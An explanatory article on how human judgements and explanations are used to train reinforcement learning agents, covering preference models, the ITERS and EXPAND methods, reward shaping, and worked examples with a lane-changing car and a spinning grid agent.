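# Explaining human feedback to reinforcement learning agents in natural language

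## What does a judgement tell a learning agent, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts and its surroundings change, it receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. For most jobs people want a machine to do, nobody has a good formula for the reward. Much research therefore replaces or corrects the formula using the judgements of a person who watches the agent and says "good", "bad" or "this one is better". Much less research also asks the person to explain their judgements.

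### A car that changes lanes too often

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated car on a four-lane highway. Their car illustrates the basic vocabulary. At each step the agent receives a state, here the position and speed of the car and of its four nearest neighbours. It then picks one of five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. A policy maps states to actions (strictly, to a probability for each action), and learning means changing the policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a drive, and a segment is any stretch of it. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The return is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory, and training pushes it up.

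The reward in this test depended on keeping clear of other vehicles and keeping to a safe speed. If, for illustration, each safe step earned 1 point and a collision lost 10, a car that held its lane for five steps would score 5, and so would a car that swerved across the road four times in those steps without hitting anything. Nothing in the training would favour the first car, and if a lane change gained the agent any extra reward, the swerving car would score higher. Most passengers would prefer the first car. A reward function is misspecified when its best-scoring behaviour is not what the user wants. The user in this test was a program that objected whenever the car changed lanes more than twice in five steps.

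A penalty for changing lanes would stop the agent from being indifferent to swerving, but it would also penalise some safe manoeuvres. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a published reward function with this penalty and pointed out that it discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. The passenger objects to pointless lane changes, but it is hard to compute from positions and speeds whether a lane change is pointless.

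Such problems seem to be normal in reward design. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from the research literature on driving, and for nine of them they could compare the return for crashing halfway to the destination with the return for staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score, because a moving car can collect points for progress before the impact and a small crash penalty does not cancel them. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk teenager. The papers are a few years old now, but the difficulties behind the errors remain. A driving reward has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, comfort and the interests of everyone outside the car into one number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance varies with region, weather and type of road.

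In practice, developers design rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written a first reward, watched what the agent did with it, and adjusted the weights until the behaviour looked acceptable. Human judgement was therefore already part of the process, if only informally. A developer saw something wrong, formed a view of why, and translated that view into a number by hand. Learning from human feedback tries to automate that translation.

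### Two ways to judge

Evaluative feedback, one of the two kinds that the usual methods ask a person for, is a judgement that an action or a trajectory is good or bad. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), for instance, the trainer sees a state and the action that the agent took there, and answers "good" or "bad". Gajcin and colleagues argue that single actions are often the wrong thing to judge. With the lane-changing car, for example, any one lane change may be sensible, but the third in five steps is annoying. They therefore have users mark an unwanted segment of the trajectory.

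An agent has to interpret even a bare "good" before it can learn from it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast two well-known systems. TAMER treats the person's signal as an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, while COACH treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. If a car that used to swerve constantly now swerves only sometimes, a trainer may well say "good" and mean "better than before", which TAMER would misread as praise for the remaining swerving.

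In a preference comparison, a person watches two trajectories, or two segments, and says which is better without giving either an absolute grade. Most later work builds on the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that study, paid contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

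Those hours would not be enough for a person to score every step, since the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the person's judgements, and used its output as the reward. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored all of it. A judgement therefore affects the agent's learning only through the reward model.

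### From choices to scores

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every clip a total score R, the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps. The probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives a steady drive a total of 3 and a swerving drive a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person picks the steady drive is then e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two exponentials as latent strengths that actual choices reflect noisily. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

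To fit the reward model, the training procedure starts from the recorded choices and looks for scores that make them probable. For each comparison it computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picked the steady drive, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the person picked the swerving one, the loss is −ln 0.12, about 2.1, and the procedure adjusts the scores much more, bringing them closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, repeated over all the comparisons, as logistic regression on differences in reward. A tie counts as half a choice for each option.

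The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so 103 and 101 give the same 0.88 as 3 and 1. A reward model's raw score therefore has no meaning by itself, and the sensible way to test the model is to check whether it predicts comparisons that were not in its training data. People also make mistakes when they compare, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, however far apart the totals are.

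*PrefMoE* (2026), a method for handling unreliable preference data, still starts from this recipe. So does *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), in which annotators compare pairs of driving trajectories and mark the more ethically appropriate one.

### One bit, many reasons

The formula takes in two clips and one choice between them. The choice carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Often it carries less. If the reward model already expects the steady drive to win with probability 0.88, the choice carries about half a bit on average. As early as 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan complained in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that comparisons are much easier for people than demonstrating the behaviour, but far less informative.

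Asking more questions of the same sort does not always make up for the shortage. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. Size and colour explain the choices equally well, so more comparisons like these would not help at all.

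The formula shows how complete the ambiguity is. Let the score be a weight on size plus a weight on redness, with one unit of each for the large red box and none for the small blue one. Three quite different reward models then make identical predictions on every training pair, and come apart only when the colours swap:

| Weight on size | Weight on redness | P(large red beats small blue) | P(large blue beats small red) |
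|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The three rows would stay tied even after a thousand more comparisons of a large red box with a small blue one. Colour is a spurious feature here, meaning that it accompanies the preferred behaviour in the training data but is not the reason for the preference. Relying on it instead of the real reason is called causal confusion, which Hwang and colleagues later provoke deliberately in simulation.

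Suppose a person compares two clips of a car driving and prefers clip A, in which the car changed lanes once, to clip B, in which it changed lanes four times. If the car in A also drove more slowly, kept further from a lorry and spent longer in the right-hand lane, the comparison supports a penalty on speed just as well as a penalty on changing lanes. Evaluative feedback also leaves out the reason for the judgement. Guan and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn from a "bad" why it made a mistake.

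An alternative to explanations is to choose more informative pairs. A single comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would separate the first row of the table from the second, and there is a good deal of research on picking such pairs. But a person or an algorithm must first identify colour as a possible reason, and the agent must have produced a suitable pair of clips. That is easy with two features, but real clips differ in dozens of ways at once. It then seems less work to ask the person, who usually knows the reason already.

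### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is the reason a user gives for a judgement, and it can take several forms. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and even switching a robot off as evidence about one hidden reward. Explanations fit this existing view of feedback because they are more evidence about the same reward.

- A marked feature. The person points to the aspect of the behaviour that mattered, the named feature. Basu and colleagues let people pick from seven driving features after each comparison. Guan and colleagues had trainers mark objects on the screen with boxes; their illustration is a stop sign, as the reason why braking was right.
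- A marked action. The person picks out the steering moves that changed lanes.
- A rule. Gajcin and colleagues accept short conditions in the style of a database query. For the car, one could read: the number of lane changes in this segment is greater than two.
- Free text, such as "I prefer this one because it only changes lanes when it has to".

These differ a lot in how much they convey. A choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits, nearly three times the maximum for the comparison it accompanies. Yet none of the seven features that Basu and colleagues offered counts lane changes, so a passenger who dislikes swerving would have to pick a related feature, such as distance from the lane centre, or use the "I don't know" option that they also tried. In the highway test of Gajcin and colleagues, the simulated user marked the car's sideways position, which identifies the right variable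 but not what was wrong with it. A rule can specify what was wrong, but somebody who can write "more than two lane changes in five steps" has nearly written the missing term of the reward, and could perhaps have added it by hand. Free text requires the least preparation from the person, but the machine has to do the most interpretation.

Most early methods for attaching explanations to judgements used the structured forms. Basu and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Gajcin and colleagues all describe their systems as asking why or using explanations, but none of these systems accepts a free-form sentence. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work by Krening and by Yeh that did use natural-language advice, but they note that it required a recognition model able to understand the concepts and find the objects that people mentioned.

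People also give agents instructions and corrections, which are not explanations. "Move to the left lane now" is an instruction. "You should have stayed in the middle lane there" is a correction, which refers to something the agent did and supplies a better alternative. An explanation such as "Bad, because it kept changing lanes for no reason" prescribes no action. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They count corrections as a kind of instruction and separate both from descriptive feedback, which concerns features of behaviour instead of whole instances of it. People mix these types freely in ordinary speech. For example, "bad, you should have stayed in lane" is both a judgement and a correction.

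*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses an example about foraging for mushrooms to show how this distinction affects learning. An instruction ("pick the spotted red one") gives the listener part of a policy, and is useless in a patch where that mushroom does not grow. A description ("blue ones are bad") gives part of the reward function, which applies wherever blue mushrooms grow. In the paper's simulations, a speaker who knew the true values advised a listener who had to choose alone for one to ten rounds. Instructions worked better when the listener faced only the current patch, but descriptions worked better once it faced enough new ones. An explanation resembles a description because it tells the listener what matters rather than what to do next. However, the result assumes that speaker and listener agree on what "blue" refers to, and a system that reads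 free text cannot take that agreement for granted.

### Two hopes

Researchers collect explanations partly because they hope an explained judgement will carry over better to situations the person never saw. If the reward model learns that a person chose a box for its size, it should still favour the large box when its colour changes. Similarly, a car whose passenger complained about needless lane changes should avoid them on unfamiliar roads too. Hwang and colleagues make this case most directly.

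Explaining a judgement is also meant to make the agent need the person less often. Gajcin and colleagues aim to reduce both the user's effort and the frequency of feedback, reasoning that one judgement with a reason attached can replace many without one. But contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds for a comparison, and typing out a reason takes most people longer, so a method can ask for fewer judgements and still take more of the person's time.

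## How can an explained complaint correct a faulty reward?

Much of a misspecified reward is usually correct. The highway car's reward lacked only a penalty for swerving. Replacing it with one learned from comparisons would require people to teach the agent again that crashing is bad. Reward shaping instead keeps the existing reward and adds a term to it. In ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping), a method built by Gajcin and colleagues, that term comes from a user's complaints, and the user's explanations determine which other behaviour each complaint covers.

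In the simplest test, an agent on a five-by-five grid should reach a goal square. It can step forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for a turn. A designer who wrote this presumably wanted short routes, but the reward penalizes only steps, so the agent turns on the spot and never reaches the goal.

### From a complaint to a penalty

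ITERS first trains the agent on the faulty reward alone, for 20,000 steps in the grid and 10,000 in the other two tests. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the current state and estimates a Q-value for each action. An action's Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value.

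Training pauses, and the user sees the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward. These are worth inspecting because a flawed reward function causes harm by scoring bad behaviour too highly.

The user marks the start and end of an unwanted segment and explains the mark with a feature, an action or a rule. In the grid, for instance, the user marks four turns that leave the agent where it began and gives the four turning actions as the explanation.

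ITERS then makes 10,000 variants of the marked segment. This technique, called augmentation, creates new training examples by changing parts of an old one and keeping its label. Here ITERS keeps the four turns in every variant and randomizes the agent's position, its orientation and the goal's position. When the user names a feature, the variants keep that feature's values, with a little random noise if the feature is continuous. When the user writes a rule, ITERS generates random segments that satisfy it. The idea extends EXPAND, Guan and colleagues' method, from single states to stretches of behaviour.

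A second neural network learns from these variants to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour like that in a given segment. This reward model has to predict only the complaints, because the existing reward covers the rest of the task. Its training data start with trajectories from an agent that has thoroughly learned the faulty reward, all labelled zero because nobody has complained yet. After the first complaint, the 10,000 variants are added with the label one.

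ITERS also searches the older examples for segments that match the new complaint and adds one to their labels. It compares only the details the user named, so the label of an old trajectory full of turning on the spot changes from zero to one, even if the agent was in a different square at the time. If the user marks the same behaviour again in a later round, the matching labels rise to two, so the count roughly measures how much the user minds the behaviour.

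Training now resumes with a corrected reward:

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, R_s(\text{the last few states and actions})$$

Here R_env is the original reward, R_s is the count that the second network predicts, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight complaints get. Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign in this equation, which would reward the agent for behavior the user complained about. Their text describes a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the minus sign gives the intended effect. After more training, the user sees ten new trajectories, and the loop repeats until the user is satisfied or a set number of rounds has passed.

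### When does walking beat turning?

Suppose the goal is four steps straight ahead. Walking there brings a penalty of 4 and a reward of 1, for a return of −3. Turning on the spot gives a higher return of 0, however long the episode lasts.

Now let λ be 0.1. After one mark, each step of turning on the spot costs about 0.1 (ignoring the first few turns, before the pattern is complete). In an episode of 20 steps the turning agent loses 2, which is still better than −3. In an episode of 40 steps it loses 4, and walking wins. The two are equal at 30 steps. After three marks turning costs 0.3 per step, and the break-even point falls to 10. The same sum for other values of λ gives the episode length beyond which walking scores better:

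| λ | After one mark | After three marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 steps | 100 steps |
| 0.05 | 60 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.2 | 15 steps | 5 steps |

These figures are an illustration, not results from the paper. Repeated marks matter because the count multiplies λ, so a user can make up for a small λ by adding more marks.

The sum counts a penalty at step 30 as much as one at step 1. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead shrink later rewards with a discount factor, γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, each step counts for nine tenths as much as the step before it. The penalties for turning forever after one mark are then 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1, while the penalties for walking to the goal add up to 2.71. One mark would therefore never make turning worse than walking to the goal, however long the episode. Three marks raise the total for endless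 turning to 3, which is only just enough.

### Three tests with a simulated user

In all three tests, the user was a program that applied a fixed rule and supplied a fixed explanation. Gajcin and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds and averaged the results. Their benchmark was an agent trained on the "true" reward, which ITERS never used.

| Test | What the faulty reward omits | What the simulated user marks | Explanation | λ tried | Best λ |
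|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | Actions: the four turns | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Feature: the car's sideways position | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Inventory | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | Rule: more than five non-zero orders | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |

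The inventory agent decides how much stock to buy each day for two weeks, with random demand that averages 30 items a day. Its reward rises with sales and falls with purchases and shortages. With ITERS, the agent matched the benchmark within the 30 rounds when λ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, and did so soonest at 0.5. When λ was 0.01, it did better than an agent trained with the faulty reward alone but did not match the benchmark.

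On the highway, the agent came down to the benchmark's number of lane changes within 50 rounds only when λ was 2, the largest value tested, and not when it was 0.5 or 1. The comparison used lane changes rather than total reward because the total scores of agents trained on the two rewards barely differed. The car learned to change lanes less often, but it is unclear what it gave up in speed or safety to do so.

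In GridWorld, a λ of 0.1 brought the agent to benchmark performance within 50 rounds, while 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to get it there. Unexpectedly, 0.2 also did worse than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues believe that a strong signal puts a large penalty on every action and so discourages good behaviour along with bad.

That explanation can't be complete. A uniform penalty on every step would still favour walking to the goal, because arriving ends the episode and stops the penalty. The damage more likely comes from how the agent learns than from which behaviour scores best. For example, this agent can only turn clockwise, so facing left takes three turns, one fewer than the four in the complaint, and a network that generalises loosely may penalise those too. When the agent turns four times and then steps forward, the forward step can also be penalised, because the network's output depends on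 several recent steps. With a large λ, an agent that is still mostly spinning could learn from such episodes that walking brings a penalty. The paper reports no test of either possibility.

Gajcin and colleagues set λ by hand, and the best value differed by a factor of 20 between tests. They could see which value had worked by checking against the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. The user would have to judge each value by watching more of the agent's behaviour.

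### Why the safe kind of shaping would fail

Most research on reward shaping assumes that the original reward is right but slow to learn from, as when the agent gets nothing until it reaches a distant goal. Extra rewards along the way can help. They can also backfire, since adding an arbitrary reward can change which policy is best, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) points out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks, and the agent receives an extra

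$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from state s to state s′. This is potential-based shaping.

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent that turns on the spot starts at potential −4, and the goal has potential 0. With γ still at 0.9, the four steps to the goal earn extras of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which total exactly 4 after discounting. An agent that turns on the spot stays at potential −4 and earns an extra 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 each time, which also totals 4 after discounting over an endless episode. Because shaping adds the same amount to both behaviours, turning is still 2.71 ahead of walking to the goal.

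The same happens with any choice of potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. When the extras are added up along a trajectory, each state's potential cancels against the next term, leaving only the first and last potentials. In an endless episode, the last one shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The first depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, including the order of the bad ones.

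*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a summary sometimes given of this result, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single steps of a loop can earn some, like the 0.4 per turn above, but no policy can raise its total by looping. For the same reason, no potential can add a net penalty for looping, which is what the user in GridWorld needs.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The shaping therefore acts as a set of initial guesses, which experience of the actual reward gradually overrides. Good guesses can make learning much faster, but they cannot change what the agent is learning to maximise.

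The best policy under the faulty reward is the one the user dislikes, so ITERS has to change it and give up the guarantee that potential-based extras provide. According to the theorem, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates it, these are the only extras based on single transitions that preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward. The mathematics doesn't ensure that an ITERS penalty removes only the unwanted behaviour. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extras that were not potential-based, and an ITERS penalty could introduce bugs of its own. The practical protection is that the user looks at the agent again in the next round and can object to whatever has gone wrong.

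### A penalty that remembers more than the agent

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward depends on the current state and action. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin's (2025) doctoral thesis, gives this standard definition, and a DQN relies on it. The ITERS penalty instead depends on the last several steps, but the agent sees only the current state.

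An agent that has just arrived in a square facing north observes the same state as one that has been spinning there for ten steps and happens to face north again. The first agent gets no penalty for turning, while the second gets a penalty of 0.1 or more. But a DQN has only one Q-value for turning in that state, so its estimate ends up somewhere between the two, depending on how often each case came up in training. It can learn that turning there is somewhat penalized, but not that the fourth turn is penalized and the first isn't.

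The agent's lack of memory hardly matters in the grid, where a good route doesn't require any. It matters more on the highway, because the simulated user objects only to the third lane change in five steps and the state doesn't record recent lane changes. The agent can therefore only change lanes less often in general, which may mean giving up some overtaking that the user would have accepted. The inventory agent sees its current stock but not how many orders it has placed this week. It can still stay under the limit by ordering in larger batches when stock runs low.

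The tests may have been too easy for ITERS in this respect. The penalties missing from the faulty rewards, for a turn, a lane change or a delivery, can apply to single actions. An agent that treats the user's complaint as a general penalty for changing lanes could therefore end up close to the benchmark. A more demanding test would check whether the car still makes two quick lane changes when they are useful. The usual way to handle a penalty that depends on several steps is to include the last few steps in the state the agent sees, which turns the penalty back into an ordinary reward but gives the agent a larger input to learn from.

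### Do the explanations do the work?

Gajcin and colleagues did not test a version of ITERS that learned from the marked segments alone, without explanations. They argue that earlier methods are unsuitable for comparison because those methods assume that human feedback agrees with the environment's reward. That may be true, but this test would not have required an earlier method. The results show that this loop can repair a faulty reward, but without that test they don't show how much of the repair depends on the explanations.

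A reward can be repaired without explanations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that also keeps a faulty reward and learns a correction to add to it, but learns it from preference comparisons alone. Each comparison is between a trajectory from the current agent and one from a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations and need not be very good. The correction applies to single transitions, so it avoids the memory problem.

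Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also take more care over where the correction applies. If the faulty reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the correction can fix the ranking by raising the score of the better one or lowering the score of the worse one. Their training procedure favours lowering the worse one, because they think most faulty rewards err by rewarding something too highly. Where the faulty reward already ranks a pair correctly, the procedure keeps the correction close to zero. When they removed these two preferences, learning became less stable and returns fell in all four of their test environments, which covered pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid of tomato plants. ITERS can only lower scores, and it has no comparable rule for leaving good behaviour alone, apart from the trajectories it labels zero at the start.

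Agents trained with the full procedure matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four environments. The preferences again came from a simulated user, and the experiments again used three seeds. In the insulin task, however, training the agent for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made its performance worse. No one has tested the two methods on the same task, so we don't know whether explanations would have reduced the feedback needed for either repair.

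ITERS's developers have published tests only with a simulated user. It had an exact definition of the behavior it was meant to reject, and in the highway task it marked every offending segment in each round, more than a hundred in an average run. The 2023 paper proposes a user study as future work. In her thesis, Gajcin lists ITERS among earlier projects that the thesis does not cover, and her publication list includes neither a later version nor a user study. Her later research is mostly about explanations that agents give to people, rather than the reverse.

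The method also requires episodic tasks, because it shows the user whole episodes. A warehouse robot that runs all day would need another way of choosing what to show. Another weakness is that ITERS creates the 10,000 variants by randomising the parts the explanation doesn't name, without regard to physics. In a highway variant, the car's sideways position follows a path it actually drove, but its speed and the surrounding traffic can change in physically impossible ways from one step to the next. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the randomisation is simple and hope to generate more realistic variants.

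## How does naming what matters turn one judgement into many examples?

Suppose the person who prefers the large red toy box to the small blue one adds "because it's bigger". A program can now swap the two colours, keep the larger box as the preferred one, and add the result to the training data. The new comparison, which the person never saw, says that a large blue box beats a small red one. The three reward models were tied on the original pair, but on the new pair the loss is 0.13 for the model that scores only size, 0.69 for the model that scores both, and 2.1 for the model that scores only redness, so training now favours size.

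If only the named features matter, the judgement should stay the same however the others change. ITERS relied on this when it made 10,000 variants of each complaint. Two other methods depend on it more directly and have been better tested. In EXPAND, people draw boxes around the objects that mattered. In pragmatic feature preferences, they say which features of two options decided their choice.

### When the label survives

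Decision theorists have a name for part of this principle, preferential independence. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it as follows. Split the features of an option into a set X and the rest, Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any settings x₁ and x₂ of X and any settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

$$x_1 y_1 \succeq x_2 y_1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1 y_2 \succeq x_2 y_2$$

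where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". Someone who prefers large to small among red boxes must also prefer large to small among blue ones.

Both options in each of these comparisons have the same Y, so the definition applies only when everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it does not determine which option is preferred when one is better on X and worse on Y. Two real trajectories nearly always differ in both X and Y, so exchanging their unnamed features requires a stronger condition.

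If the reward is a sum over features, the condition is easy to work out. Let N be the preferred option's lead on the named features, and let u₁ to u_k be its leads on the k unnamed ones, some of them perhaps negative. The person's choice reflects the total, N + u₁ + … + u_k. Exchanging the values of one unnamed feature flips the sign of its u. The label therefore stays right under every possible exchange only if

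$$N > |u_1| + |u_2| + \dots + |u_k|$$

An explanation is complete enough for this purpose if the features it leaves unnamed matter so little that they could not overturn the choice, even if they all favoured the other option.

People's explanations are probably not that complete, because a person may leave out a feature that matters to them simply because they didn't think of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes the same problem in demonstrations. If a robot sees no consistent pattern in how far a person keeps from an obstacle, the distance may be unimportant to the person, or they may not have been thinking about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) treat the two cases differently. Their robot starts with a weight close to zero for features that look irrelevant to the task. If the person seems to have neglected a feature, the robot starts with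 no estimate of its weight and asks them to compare trajectories that differ in it. With simulated teachers and a robot arm carrying objects over a table, this starting point gave 13% more reward after five questions than the usual one, which trusts the demonstrations on every feature. It also helped in a study with 12 people, although the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features in that study. The simulated robot needed a language model's guess about the task to tell irrelevant features from neglected ones, a distinction that is lost if everything unmentioned is treated as irrelevant.

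The sum above also assumes that features do not interact. In an example from *CP-nets*, a diner wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. If the diner is served fish soup, chooses white, and gives the wine as the reason, the explanation is honest, but a program that changes the soup and keeps the label will produce a false example. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives a robotics example in which distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot, so someone watching a robot near a cold stove has no reason to mention it. A program can then safely vary the distance as long as it doesn't also vary the heat. The paper proposes asking about one feature at a time, such as which of two states respects the laptop better, so that the robot learns how the situation changes each feature's importance.

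The altered examples also have to be realistic, or at least keep their meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that standard image changes that ignore content can hide or destroy the part of the picture the agent needs. It cites EXPAND, in which a person marks the parts to leave unchanged, as one solution.

### EXPAND: blurring what nobody boxed

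EXPAND trains a DQN that takes a game's raw pixels as input. Every few episodes, a trainer watches a video of a recent trajectory, judges the agent's actions and draws boxes around the objects that matter. Object detection and tracking software can propose boxes and carry them from frame to frame, so in a driving game the trainer mostly removes boxes around objects that don't matter.

The program then makes five copies of each judged state, blurring everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each. If x is the image, G(x) is a blurred version of it, and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, each copy is

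$$f(x) = x \odot M + G(x) \odot (1 - M)$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Guan and colleagues print M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the important objects and leave the background sharp. Their text and pictures make clear that they blur the background. They chose blurring because it hides objects without adding new ones. Black rectangles would hide things as well, but in some games a small black block means something. In one of their own tests, for example, a black square marks a taxi's destination.

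Training uses the copies in two ways. One is the *advantage loss*, which turns "good" and "bad" into constraints on the agent's Q-values. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus that of the action the agent currently rates highest, so it is zero for the highest-rated action and negative for all others. Suppose a driving agent approaching a stop sign has a Q-value of 2.3 for steering, 2.0 for braking and 1.5 for coasting.

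- If the trainer calls braking good, the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. It falls to zero once braking is the favourite.
- If the trainer calls steering bad, the loss is the distance from steering's value down to a point just below the runner-up. With the margin of 0.05 used in the experiments, that is 2.3 − (2.0 − 0.05) = 0.35.
- If the trainer calls coasting bad, the loss is zero, because the agent was not going to coast anyway.

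Unlike in TAMER and COACH, "good" in EXPAND means that the action is right in that state, whatever the agent's current policy is. The program computes the advantage loss on the original image and on every blurred copy, so a single "good" for braking also teaches the agent to brake when the stop sign is sharp and the trees behind it are blurred.

The program also uses the copies to compute an *invariance loss*, which penalises differences in Q-values between the original image and each copy. If braking has a value of 2.0 in the original and 1.6 in a blurred copy, the loss includes the difference of 0.4. The program averages these differences over all copies and actions, multiplies the average by 0.1, and adds the result to the advantage loss. The agent also keeps learning from the game's score as usual.

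The trainer explained only the judgement on braking, but the invariance loss covers all actions. It therefore also treats the blurred parts of the image as irrelevant to the value of steering, which is wrong if they include a car in the next lane. Trainers can avoid this by drawing generous boxes around what matters, as the program that supplied most of the explanations in the experiments did.

### Five games

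That program used networks already trained to play each game to judge the actions, and hand-written code to draw the boxes. Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with DQN-Feedback, the same system without the explanations, and with DQN-TAMER, an older method that learns from evaluative feedback and the game's reward. They averaged every result over five random seeds.

| Task | What the program boxed | EXPAND's result |
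|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi (deliver the right passenger) | Taxi, passenger, destination | Near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples |
| Pong | Both paddles and the ball | Near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples |
| Enduro (overtake cars for 1,000 steps) | Lanes, own car, cars ahead | A score above 60 after 80,000 samples; DQN-TAMER took 120,000 |
| Asterix | Nearby targets and enemies | Considerably higher score than DQN-TAMER |
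| Montezuma's Revenge (first room) | The player, and nearby items such as the key, ladders and monster | Higher score than DQN-TAMER, level with DQN-Feedback |

A sample here is one step of play. The agent asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so whenever it needed fewer steps to learn, it also needed fewer judgements.

EXPAND and DQN-Feedback differ only in the explanations, so comparing them tests whether the explanations help. ITERS lacked this kind of test. The explanations helped in four games out of five, but the judgements and boxes came from programs that made few mistakes. People gave feedback only in Enduro, where three graduate students acted as trainers over three runs per method. EXPAND again did clearly better than DQN-Feedback for the same amount of the trainers' time. This is encouraging, but three students in one game is a small sample.

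Guan and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same boxes, mostly without success. One was attention alignment, which works well in image classification. The program computes a heat map of the pixels that the network relies on and penalises any mismatch with the trainer's boxes. The agent learned no usable policy in any of the five games. According to the paper, this is probably because matching the boxes and earning reward are different goals that can conflict, and deep reinforcement learning is already unstable. Another alternative trained a second network to predict the boxes in states that nobody had judged, then removed everything outside them. It improved on plain feedback in Pong but hurt performance in the visually busier games, where the predictions were probably worse. EXPAND avoids this problem because it alters only states for which it has boxes from the trainer.

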